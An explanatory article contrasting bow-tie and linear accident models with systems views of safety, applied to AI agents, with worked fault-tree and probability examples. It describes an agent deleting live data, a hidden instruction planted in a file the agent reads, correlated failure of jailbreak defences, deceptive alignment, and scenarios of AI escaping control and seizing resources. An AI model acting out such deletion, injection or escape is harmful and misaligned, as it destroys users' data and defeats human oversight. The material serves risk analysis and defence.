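# Bow-tie and linear causal models of safety versus systems views of AI safety

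## What do the two views of safety disagree about?

Safety engineers try to prevent deaths, injuries and other losses from technology. They use two broad kinds of accident model, which are general accounts of how accidents happen. Engineers who use a linear causal model explain an accident as a sequence of events running one way from cause to harm, and try to interrupt the sequence. Their best-known diagram is the bow-tie, which shows the causes of an unwanted event on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers who take the systems view explain the same accident by how people, organisations and machines affect one another, and try to change those interactions. Engineers developed both kinds of model through work on factories, aircraft and chemical plants, and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers now use both.

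*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) explains the same hospital accident from both views. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known advocate of the systems view, so her account of the linear explanation is not a sympathetic one. In the linear version, a nurse does not give a patient a required drug before surgery, and the patient is harmed. The investigator works back from the harm to the missed dose and names the nurse's omission as the root cause, the event that set off the rest. On this account, the hospital lacked a barrier, something that stops one event from leading to the next. A checklist item or a second person confirming the dose before surgery might have provided one.

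The second version starts earlier and includes more factors. The nurse had never given this drug in similar cases, and no patient had come to harm. But the operation was new to the hospital, this time the patient needed the drug, and nobody told the nurse. The handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, because it had never needed to. The electronic record had no entry for who was responsible, and staff could not easily tell from it whether anyone had given the dose. Everyone assumed that someone else was giving it. Past success had reinforced the habit of leaving the drug out, and neither the record nor the handover gave anyone the feedback that would have corrected it.

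Investigators applied systems methods after the third such omission, which suggests that the hospital's response to the first two had missed something. A causal chain might also have found it. The checklist line might have prevented all three omissions, and an investigator who kept asking why the nurse omitted the dose would have uncovered much of the second version. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, grants that an analyst can extend a chain back to management decisions and regulators' approvals, and that the stopping point is arbitrary. She objects that analysts usually stop at the operator. They could add a box for the designer who chose a confusing feature, but she has never seen anyone do it. Part of the difficulty is that a chain is a sequence of events, and a record with no entry for responsibility does not happen at any particular moment, so it has no obvious place in the chain.

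### Hazards, barriers and systems

Leveson's example of a causal chain is a tank that explodes. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal. The tank ruptures because the operating pressure is too high for the weakened metal, and the fragments injure people or damage equipment. Engineers can put barriers at several points in the chain, such as a desiccant to keep the moisture out, a stainless steel coating to prevent corrosion, and a screen around the tank to catch the fragments. Designers of nuclear plants also use successive barriers. Cladding surrounds the fuel, a shutdown system stops the reaction if the cladding fails, and a containment building encloses the reactor in case the other barriers fail.

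The two traditions use "hazard" in different senses, which can easily cause misunderstanding. Users of bow-ties mean a source of possible harm, such as a pressurised tank. This hazard exists from the day the operators fill the tank, and their task is to keep control of it. Leveson means a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug. That hazard exists only once the system enters the state, and the task is to keep the system out of it. Leveson's hazard is therefore closer to what bow-tie users call the top event, the moment when people lose control of the source.

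The system in question is usually sociotechnical, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and oversee it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew such a system as a stack, with government at the top, then regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers and its staff, and the hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, policies and plans pass down the stack, and reports and reviews pass up. In decades of work on industrial risk at Risø, a Danish national laboratory, Rasmussen had found that a separate academic discipline studied each level. He had also found that when engineers fixed one local feature to improve safety, people often adapted in unpredicted ways that cancelled the gain.

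Observations of that kind lead systems theorists to call safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact and belongs to no part alone. Leveson's simplest illustration is a gun, which is safe to fire in an empty desert, pointing away from oneself, but extremely dangerous to fire in a crowded shopping mall, even though it is equally reliable in both places. *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, interprets Leveson as holding that the parts and their interactions explain an emergent property, even though no part has it.

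### Three meanings of "linear"

Advocates of the systems view criticize the older models as linear. The word has at least three meanings, and participants in the debate often confuse them.

"Linear" most often means a one-way sequence, in which events follow a fixed order and each causes the next. Such a sequence can have junctions. Leveson counts the tank diagram as a linear chain even though the tank ruptures only when weak metal and high pressure coincide. She also describes each event as both necessary and sufficient for the next. That is too strict for any diagram with alternative routes, because if either of two causes can produce an event, neither is necessary.

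Mathematicians call a relation linear if it is proportional (y = kx), so that doubling the cause doubles the effect. A chain of events need not behave like that. Suppose an accident requires two independent failures, with probabilities p and q. The probability of both is pq, so halving both p and q cuts the risk to a quarter rather than a half. Leveson warns against confusing proportion with sequence, and accuses Erik Hollnagel, another prominent critic of chain models, of doing so throughout his books.

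"Linear" can also mean having no feedback loops. Slater and Hill (2024), in *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers*, describe bow-ties as acyclic digraphs, which are diagrams whose arrows never lead back to where they started. A system can have feedback and still be linear in the mathematical sense, as with a heater whose output is proportional to the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. A one-way sequence never contains a loop, but a diagram without loops can also have arrows running from one condition to many events. Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant whose gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, had many defences. According to Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, flawed design, inadequate maintenance and economic pressure undermined them, and the refrigeration was one of the protections that the plant had switched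 off. A single chain cannot show one pressure weakening several barriers, but a branching diagram without loops can.

Safety engineers disagree mainly about sequence and feedback. An engineer can draw a bow-tie without believing that harm is proportional to its cause.

A standard example in the disagreement about sequence is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Leveson's lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, give a chain version in which a deckhand overslept and did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them, the captain was in a hurry, and the ferry left the dock and capsized. Rasmussen's version also includes the shipyard that had added equipment, the truck companies that routinely overloaded and the managers who allowed excess passengers, all of whom had reduced the ship's stability. Other managers had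 transferred the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each was saving money in one part of the business, and none could see what the others had done to the defences, which were left so weak that a single act by one person could cause the accident. Rasmussen's diagram of these causes is a tree with no loops. It improves on the chain by being broader, but an engineer could in principle get the same breadth from a large enough fault tree, the standard diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes.

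Feedback is harder for the older models to represent. Leveson reports that agencies in some industries tried to promote safety by rewarding the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. People hid minor incidents, so nobody investigated them or removed their causes, and serious accidents increased. Hiding incidents also kept the counts low, which earned more rewards and encouraged more hiding. A chain can represent any such loop as a dated sequence of events, but the sequence only records passes round the loop that have already occurred, whereas an engineer who has drawn the loop has a reason to expect the next one.

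### From dominoes to feedback

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the domino model in 1931. Its five dominoes stood for the steps towards an injury. Heinrich thought the third, an unsafe act or condition, was the easiest to remove, which in practice put the blame on workers. Later authors added management to the row. Another approach treated injury as the result of energy reaching a body, and a barrier as anything between the two. The Wikipedia article *Bow-tie diagram* credits Haddon, an American physician, with pointing out the importance of energy sources. In 1990 the psychologist James Reason drew an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident can happen only when the holes line up.

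The sociologist Charles Perrow had by then begun the other tradition with a 1984 book arguing that in some systems small failures interact in ways no one foresees, so that accidents are normal. His article *Normal Accidents*, on the same theme, also uses "linear" to describe plants instead of models. It calls a dam linear because people can comprehend a failure in one part of it. Rasmussen argued in 1997 that companies under cost pressure migrate towards accidents. Leveson then built STAMP, a model in which losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and Hollnagel built FRAM, a method for tracing how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine into an accident. Leveson, however, classes Hollnagel's model as a linear chain, along with the domino and Swiss cheese models.

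Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside brought the dispute into AI safety in 2022 with a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, in which they criticized the field for ignoring "nonlinear causality". They applied the term to feedback loops, multiple causes and butterfly effects, each of which departs from a different kind of linearity.

The two camps still disagree on three questions. The first is whether causal chains leave out important causes. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the company's chief executive said that "accidents always involve a chain of events" and proposed to break this chain with a software fix. Leveson asked whether competition from Airbus, the regulator's limited resources and the growing autonomy it had given Boeing had also contributed. She admitted that she was speculating, because the accident reports had not yet been published. If these factors did contribute,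 the software fix would have left them in place for the next aircraft.

The two views also disagree about whether systems methods find the causes that chain models omit. Even when an accident model allows for management pressure and safety culture, analysts may overlook them or disagree about what they have found. Leveson presents her approach as extending the older assumptions, not replacing them, and acknowledges that scientific comparisons with traditional tools are only beginning.

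The last disagreement is about what engineers lose when a model includes everything. Leveson says in her slides that every model leaves things out, that it is hard to know beforehand what is irrelevant, and that no causality model is right or wrong, only more or less useful. When her group wrote a specification of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, they worked out that it had at least 10^40 states, of which no one could examine more than a tiny fraction. She uses that number to argue against FRAM, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a complete model, and STAMP users also have to decide what to leave out.

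## How does a bow-tie work, and how is it applied to AI?

Engineers draw a bow-tie diagram around the top event, which is the loss of control over a hazard. Lines from the causes converge on the top event and then spread out to the consequences, giving the diagram its shape. Engineers place barriers along these lines.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can operate other software as well as write text. The agent tidies the company's databases and, for that work, can delete production data, the live records that customers depend on.

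### Drawing the diagram

The engineers begin with the hazard, which here is the agent's ability to delete production data. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, publishes standard definitions for bow-ties. Its definition of a hazard covers operations and activities as well as materials, so a hazard can be something the company wants. The company could remove this hazard by taking away the agent's permission to delete, and would then need no bow-tie, but the agent could no longer do its job.

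The top event comes next, when the agent deletes live data that somebody still needs. The engineers have to choose this event with some care. If they chose "customers lose their records for good", restoring a backup would count as prevention, and the diagram would show little about the hours after a deletion. Choosing "an employee makes a careless request" would be too early, because nobody would yet have lost control of anything.

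The engineers list the threats on the left, each on its own line. In a bow-tie, a threat is an event that could cause the top event. For example, an employee might ask the agent to clear out old records, and the agent might mistake live records for old ones. An outsider might also hide an instruction in a file that the agent reads. The consequences on the right might be a few hours' outage while staff restore the data, or permanent data loss.

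Preventive barriers sit between a threat and the top event. The company has two against careless requests. Software compares every deletion command with a list of what the agent may delete, and a member of staff then approves or refuses the command. Mitigating barriers sit to the right of the top event. In this case, the company restores data from backups. CCPS requires a preventive barrier to be able to stop the threat completely by itself, whereas a mitigating barrier need only make the consequence less severe.

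Barriers also weaken. An approver who sees hundreds of harmless commands a day may start to approve them without reading them. Bow-tie users call a condition that weakens a barrier a degradation factor, and draw it on a side branch leading to that barrier. They put degradation controls, such as a cap on the number of commands each approver receives, on the same branch. Some diagrams, which CCPS calls multi-level bow-ties, add further branches to show what could weaken these controls.

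### What counts as a barrier

Without rules for what counts as a barrier, people tend to put everything on the diagram. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, reproduce a drilling contractor's bow-tie for keeping control of an oil well, with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers. They warn that so many barriers can persuade managers that an accident cannot happen. They therefore require each barrier to be effective (capable of stopping the threat), independent (sharing no significant cause of failure with the threat or with another barrier on the line) and auditable (somebody can check that it works). Engineers who apply this rule usually end up with one to five barriers per threat.

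Some barriers are passive, such as the wall around a storage tank that holds any liquid that leaks. An active barrier has to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. An emergency shutdown valve therefore counts as a barrier only when combined with the pressure sensor and controller that make it close. In the invented company, the permission check is a complete barrier, because the software reads the command, compares it with the list and blocks it. A backup copy on a disk is only part of a barrier, because somebody also has to notice that data is missing, choose which copy to restore and restore it.

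The rule excludes training, audits, maintenance programmes and contractor management, which affect many or all of the barriers but cannot stop an accident in progress. Johnson and colleagues describe an operator who controls a chemical reaction that produces heat. The operator's competence cannot by itself keep the reactor under control, so they would draw it as a degradation control, and only because this barrier is critical. For other barriers, they leave competence to the company's safety management system, since repeating it beside every barrier would clutter the diagram. Similarly, they note that a Swiss cheese diagram of the Texas City oil refinery explosion shows 17 problems with equipment and management, not all of which were failed barriers.

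Systems theorists complain that chain models omit management and culture. Bow-tie specialists deliberately keep these influences off the main lines so that the diagram stays readable, and they expect managers to use it alongside a management system that covers the rest. Someone who sees only the diagram may not notice that one budget cut can weaken a dozen barriers.

Johnson and colleagues also recommend using the diagram in regular meetings, where operators, maintenance staff and engineers ask what has changed, what state each barrier is in, whether it is safe to continue, what needs strengthening now and what can wait. They suggest marking each barrier's state with simple colours, such as green for effective and red for missing. Some companies tried numerical scores but gave them up because people could spend a lot of time on the scoring system and could also manipulate it.

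### Fault trees and event trees

The bow-tie combines two older diagrams. The left side is a simplified fault tree, and the right side is an event tree, in which engineers start from an event and work forward to its possible outcomes. Pilkington points out in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* that the two share the top event, so engineers can join them there.

A fault tree uses gates to show how causes combine. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. The same gates are implicit in a bow-tie. Each barrier is an AND gate, because a threat gets past only if it arrives and the barrier fails. The point where the threats meet at the top event is an OR gate, because any one of them is enough to cause it.

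A full fault tree can also show why each barrier fails. Call the risky request R. Suppose the permission check fails if the agent is running under an administrator's account (A) or if the list does not recognise the command as a deletion (B). Suppose human approval fails if the approver misreads the command (C) or if nobody answers in time and the system lets the command through (D). The agent then deletes the data if

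R AND (A OR B) AND (C OR D).

Multiplying this out, as in ordinary algebra, gives four combinations: {R, A, C}, {R, A, D}, {R, B, C} and {R, B, D}. These are the minimal cut sets, groups of basic events that are enough to cause the top event but would not be if any member were missing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using cut sets to decide which weaknesses to measure and repair first. An analyst would look hardest at the sets with the fewest events. If running under an administrator's account also let the agent skip human approval, {R, A} would be a cut set, although a bow-tie would still show two barriers.

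The event tree on the right is simpler. After the top event, the engineers ask whether restoring the backups works. If it does, the company has an outage. Otherwise, the company loses the data permanently. Each additional mitigating barrier would add another yes-or-no question and split the path again.

Most bow-ties contain no numbers, but engineers can add them in the same way as to the trees. Suppose that risky requests reach the agent 25 times a year, that the permission check misses 1 in 10 and that human approval misses 1 in 5. If the failures are independent, the top event occurs

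25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5 times a year,

or once every two years on average. If restoring the backups fails 1 time in 20, permanent loss occurs 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 times a year, or once in 40 years. The remaining 0.475 top events a year end in an outage. Once in 40 years may sound reassuring, but if losses come at random at this rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%.

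The company can use these figures to compare repairs. Halving the approvers' misses would halve the frequency of both the top event and permanent loss. Halving the backups' failure rate would also halve permanent loss, but the agent would still wipe live data once every two years. The fault tree breaks down the check's misses by cause. Suppose the agent is running under an administrator's account for 1 risky request in 25, and the list fails to recognise the command for 1 in 16. Either failure causes a miss, so the check misses 1 − (24/25 × 15/16) = 0.1 of the requests, the 1 in 10 already assumed. Correcting the list would reduce the top event from 0.5 to 0.2 times a year, while correcting the account would reduce it only to about 0.31, so the company should start with the list.

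A real company would know few of these figures. Touzet and colleagues suggest asking several experts, training them to judge probabilities, and replacing each single figure with a range. If human approval might miss between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 cases, the estimated rate of permanent loss ranges from 0.0125 to 0.0625 times a year. They also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. The assumption that the safeguards fail independently matters at least as much as the figures, because approvers who trust the permission check may read less carefully.

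When engineers do this kind of calculation for a whole plant or spacecraft, they call it probabilistic risk assessment. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation at the agency gave an unacceptably low probability that a mission would succeed, which discouraged NASA from doing more of this work until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry began to use the method after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the American nuclear regulator published a handbook on fault trees in 1981.

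### Where the bow-tie came from

Nobody knows exactly who drew the first bow-tie. Pilkington thinks it grew out of the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s and was first called a butterfly diagram. Most accounts cite 1979 notes for a course on hazard analysis at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, and say the notes were presented at the University of Queensland in Australia.

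*ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), gives an earlier date and a different role for the University of Queensland. David Gill worked in ICI's Mond Division while the whole company was responding to the 1974 Flixborough explosion, which killed 28 people. A colleague, James Hawksley, remembers Gill presenting the bow-tie on a company course in 1975. The 1979 notes included Gill's internal paper, but staff at the university received them only in 2007. The 1975 date depends on Hawksley's memory, but this version explains better than the usual one how an internal British document came to be associated with an Australian university.

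Other accounts credit Derek Viner, who taught at a college in Ballarat, also in Australia. Viner reportedly drew the diagram in a 1979 lecture to explain a model of how damage develops over time, and his students reportedly named it. Victorian Collections, an online catalogue of museum holdings, lists Viner as the first co-ordinator of the college's course on occupational hazards, which took its first students that year. This is consistent with the story but doesn't confirm it. Gill and Viner could easily have had the idea separately, since both were working with ideas about causes and consequences that were common at the time.

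Viner defined the central event as the loss of control over a source of energy, such as pressure in a vessel. Later users, including CCPS, widened the definition of a hazard to include operations and activities. Without this broader definition, engineers could not draw a bow-tie for an AI agent that deletes a database, because the deletion releases no significant energy.

Shell made the method popular. In 1988 a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people, and the public inquiry concluded that operators understood far too little about their hazards. Shell paid for research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, which developed the bow-tie further and also produced the Swiss cheese model. Derek Griffiths, another ICI engineer, recalled that when he and Gill taught the ICI course to Shell staff in the Netherlands in 1991, the staff had not seen a bow-tie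 before. IChemE suggests that this may have started Shell's interest. By the end of the 1990s many other companies were using the method, and it has since spread to mining, shipping and healthcare.

### Bow-ties drawn for AI

A forum post on the safety of machine learning puts misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not want, at the start of a bow-tie. It lists two threats, "optimization" (how hard the AI pushes the world towards its goal) and "influence" (how much of the world it can affect). One barrier against optimization is to build an AI that stops when a result is good enough. Another is a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions instead of always taking the best. Barriers against influence include cutting the AI off from the outside world and not deploying it. The barriers on the right side of the bow-tie are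 an off switch and the ability to correct the AI's goals after deployment. The post explains how most of these barriers could fail and concedes that none would work against a very powerful AI.

Under the rules for fault trees, this diagram doesn't match the post's argument. The post argues that a catastrophe of this kind needs misalignment, optimization and influence together, so removing any one would prevent it. A fault tree would join these conditions with an AND gate. Separate threats in a bow-tie meet at an OR gate, because each is dangerous even if the others are absent. A reader who took the diagram literally would think that both threats needed complete barriers, when the post's argument implies that one would be enough. Optimization and influence are also properties that an AI has all the time, whereas a threat in CCPS's sense is an event. The post would be easier to defend as a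 list of ways to reduce the hazard.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also brought ideas from safety engineering to AI researchers, to analyse existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's future. It writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability rather than relying on a bow-tie, and sorts research by the term it reduces. Alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Work on the surrounding organisations and institutions can reduce all three. The multiplication sign means only that the terms interact, so the formula can't be used for calculations like the one in the data-deletion example.

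Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A success rate p has k nines, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. In the invented company, the two preventive barriers together miss 2% of risky requests, which is 1.7 nines. With the backups, 1 request in 1,000 ends in permanent loss, which is three nines. Each further nine makes a loss ten times rarer. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that developers of systems that pose an existential risk should keep adding nines, because no rate is acceptable for something that can happen only once. They also suggest dividing risk by the ability to cope, and warn that this ability may be zero after losing control of a powerful AI. In a bow-tie, the right-hand side would then have no working barriers, and safety would depend entirely on prevention.

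Hendrycks and Mazeika share the systems theorists' objections to causal chains and ask researchers to consider contributing factors such as safety culture and competitive pressure. They still recommend defence in depth, which means layering several protections, as a row of barriers does.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, drew a bow-tie whose top event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes are unplanned new capabilities, rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims. The preventive barriers are red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the AI misbehave), limits on computing power, and tools for interpreting what happens inside the model. The consequences, on the right of the diagram, are that the AI pursues its own goals, acquires resources and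 causes a global catastrophe. The mitigating barriers are internationally agreed shutdown procedures, human oversight and an incident plan.

Johnson and colleagues would probably want this diagram revised. Red teaming and interpretability tools can detect a problem, but somebody still has to decide to halt the AI and then do it, so each is only part of a barrier. Relying on human oversight makes little sense after people have lost effective control. The consequences also look like successive stages of a single sequence of events. An analyst using an event tree would ask at each stage whether anyone stopped the AI, which would give the barriers definite places. However, Touzet and colleagues meant the bow-tie only to illustrate the technique, as one entry in a table of seven methods that also includes STPA, the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's work.

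Their sketch of a fault tree has a more serious ambiguity. The top event is an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The causes are convincing fake media AND a failure of human oversight OR precise targeting of voters OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. Without brackets, this can be read in two ways. If the fakes are always necessary, every minimal cut set contains them, and reliably stopping the fakes would stop the campaign. If the AND joins only the first two causes, either targeting or amplification alone would be enough to destabilise an election. These readings lead to quite different policies, and a bow-tie would not have prompted anyone to choose between them because it doesn't show the gates.

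### What developers put in their own bow-ties

Working developers have filled in bow-ties too. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people at IBM who build AI agents, each from a different product team. Each developer placed one risk their team had already tried to reduce in the middle of an online whiteboard, then added causes, preventive controls, consequences and protective controls. The interview took about an hour and included other tasks, which suggests that beginners can produce a simple bow-tie quickly.

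The study's examples of causes are errors by the agent, failures of its tools and unexpected behaviour by users. The consequences include wrong outputs, security incidents and loss of trust. Lee and colleagues analysed the controls in more detail. They counted how many developers discussed each kind of control, and one developer could mention several kinds.

| Control | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
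| Fix the agent's steps, responses or output format in advance | 15 |
| Check the agent's work, often with another AI model | 14 |
| Show users the agent's steps, sources or limitations | 13 |
| Filter the data that goes into or out of the agent | 11 |
| Control which data and tools the agent may use | 9 |
| Narrow the purpose of tools, or make actions reversible | 8 |
| Have a person confirm, approve or revise actions | 7 |
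| Give the agent easier or narrower tasks | 5 |
| Stop the agent after a time or budget limit | 3 |

Several answers resemble the data-deletion example. A security team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top level of a file system. Another developer's agent asked for confirmation before running a function that deleted policies. A third developer designed the agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but that developer and one other said that not every action can be reversible.

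Many of these controls reduce the hazard itself, and only some are strictly barriers. One team replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow, which leaves less to lose control of but also gives up much of what made the agent useful. Lee and colleagues consider this the central difficulty. Companies make products more agentic, which creates new risks, and developers then reduce those risks by making the products less agentic. Twelve developers described a trade-off between safety measures and the agent's performance.

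The developers admitted that some of their controls were weak. One called a disclaimer about possible mistakes "a crappy solution", and it would not count as a barrier by any test because it stops nothing. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls used language models. A model that checks an agent can also make unpredictable mistakes, perhaps the same ones as the agent. Ten said that they had trouble assessing risks, for instance because they lacked realistic examples to test on, so they could draw a barrier on a bow-tie but could not say how often it would fail.

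The study provides little evidence of how well bow-ties help people find risks. The developers all worked for one company, had experience of reducing risks, and analysed a problem they already knew about. Lee and colleagues did not compare the diagrams with results from another method. In the rest of the interviews, the developers paid most attention to risks that affected their products and less to wider harms such as job losses. A blank bow-tie would not correct that, because the people filling it in choose what goes in the middle.

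### Capability thresholds and causal pathways

Several AI companies have safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger protection. A threshold makes sense only if there is a path from the ability to some harm. For biological weapons, the path might be that an untrained malicious person asks a model for help, the model supplies the missing expertise, the person makes and releases a pathogen, and people die. The company tests how much of that expertise its model could supply. Its safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, are barriers on the same path. The path and its barriers form the left side of a bow-tie and part of the right, even if the company never draws the diagram.

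The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues note. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios, each an ordered chain of events from one hazard to a concrete harm, and then estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They say most public work on AI does not do all of this. Published scenarios usually cover one subject, such as cyberattacks, and leave out part of the chain, while published estimates mostly measure what models can do.

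Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot be its result. A test score does not measure harm or its likelihood. It leaves out who would misuse the model, how well the target is defended and what else would have to go wrong. It may not even measure the intended ability, because success on a benchmark often depends on several abilities.

The data-deletion example supports them. Suppose a second company uses the same agent, with the same test scores, requests and preventive barriers, but keeps no backups. It permanently loses data 0.5 times a year, compared with 0.025 at the first company. The risk is twenty times greater, and no test of the agent could reveal the difference. A more capable agent might even be safer in this job if it misunderstood fewer requests.

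Fault trees show why thresholds can still be useful. If every minimal cut set for a harm includes a certain ability, a model without that ability cannot cause the harm, whatever else goes wrong. A company can then rely on a low score without further estimates. A high score removes that reassurance and leaves the size of the risk unknown. The argument depends on a complete list of scenarios, since a single path to the harm that does not need the ability would defeat it. It also depends on a test that the model cannot pass or fail for irrelevant reasons.

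Above the threshold, the company needs the rest of the model. Probabilities are harder to calculate for deliberate misuse than in the data-deletion example, because attackers study defences between attempts, while careless employees do not study the permission check between requests. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker learns from a hundred failed attempts how to design the next one. An analyst who multiplied the number of attempts by a fixed success rate would underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

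## How much protection do several barriers give together?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone in security recommends layers of protection "and nobody says what a layer is worth". The company with the data-deletion agent did have figures for its layers. Its permission check misses 1 risky request in 10, and its approvers miss 1 in 5. If the two fail independently, 1 risky request in 50 gets past both, but that figure changes a good deal if they don't.

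The general formula is the chain rule of probability. For these two barriers,

P(both fail) = P(check fails) × P(approval fails, given that the check has failed).

A third barrier adds a third factor, the probability that it fails given that the other two have failed. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the barriers are independent. But the company can use the approvers' ordinary miss rate only if the barriers are independent. Approvers might catch four-fifths of all risky commands and still miss most of those that got past the check, which are the only ones that can do damage. To measure the miss rate on those commands, the company would have to test its approvers on commands that the check had wrongly passed, which are harder to collect than risky commands in general.

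### Shared causes

Suppose the company keeps one inventory that labels each database as live or archived, and both the permission check and the approvers rely on it. The label is wrong for 5% of risky requests, and both barriers fail on those requests. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The barriers' overall miss rates are still the 0.1 and 0.2 that the company measured.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), gives a simple formula for this situation:

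P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂.

Here c is the probability that the shared cause strikes, and q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' failure rates when it does not. These must be lower than 0.1 and 0.2, because wrong labels already account for some of the failures. The check fails on 10% of requests, and wrong labels explain 5 of those 10 percentage points. On the remaining 95% of requests it therefore fails at a rate of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526. For the approvers the rate is 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.158. So

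P(both fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 × 0.158 = 0.058.

With 25 risky requests a year, the agent deletes live data 25 × 0.058 = 1.45 times a year, rather than 0.5. If the backups still fail 1 time in 20, the company permanently loses data about once in 14 years instead of once in 40. The chain rule also gives 0.058, because the approvers miss 58% of requests rather than 20% once the check has failed, and 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058.

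Nearly all of the 0.058 comes from the shared cause, which also limits what further barriers can achieve. If the company added three more barriers that relied on the same inventory, the top event would still occur at least 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 times a year, so correcting the labels would prevent more of these events than adding all three barriers.

Sakharov distinguishes redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function, from independence. The LHC has several systems for detecting a dangerous beam, and they measure different physical quantities. This diversity makes shared failures less likely but does not rule them out, because some of the systems may still depend on the same equipment to dump the beam. Engineers therefore have to trace each protective function from the sensor to the final action and test the whole path.

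Barriers can also fail together without sharing any component, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the risky requests are easy to recognise and half are hard. The check misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the approvers miss 4% and 36%. The averages are again 10% and 20%. Even if the failures are independent within each half, both barriers fail with probability

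½ × (0.02 × 0.04) + ½ × (0.18 × 0.36) = 0.033,

which is well above 0.02.

Real safeguards show a similar pattern. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its rules. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, both defences failed together more often than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. Most of this association disappeared when the researchers compared cases of similar difficulty, but the risk remains because a deployed system still receives the hard cases. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) adds that attacking each defence separately is not enough to measure how often they fail together, because in use a single prompt reaches all of them.

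The problem is older than language models. In the 1980s, Leveson and John Knight tested whether versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently, as engineers had hoped, and found that they did not.

### Four layers against catastrophe

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the chain rule to human survival. The three philosophers describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, and draw them as slices of Swiss cheese:

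- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have such goals.

If all four layers fail, AI destroys humanity, a phrase Cappelen and colleagues use to include near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. They calculate the probability of this outcome by multiplying the probabilities that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of success, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If every layer has a 90% chance of success, the result is 0.01%, and if every layer has a 10% chance, it is 66%. Moderate disagreements about the layers can therefore change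 the result enormously.

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. They point out that even someone who puts the chance of a plateau at 80% needs 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to bring the risk down to 5%. They think that much confidence is hard to justify because fallible people and devices implement most safety techniques, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years.

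Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that the layers overlap. People will probably need AI to oversee powerful AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi divides oversight into methods that depend on alignment and methods that do not, and gives the two kinds equal weight. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance of successful oversight falls from 50% to 25%. The chance of destruction becomes

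0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

This is an increase of 50%, not the roughly 33% that Grossi reports. Grossi then counts a ban on powerful AI as a crude third kind of oversight. After the ban and alignment have failed, only one of the three kinds is left. Its probability is 0.5 / 3, and the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%.

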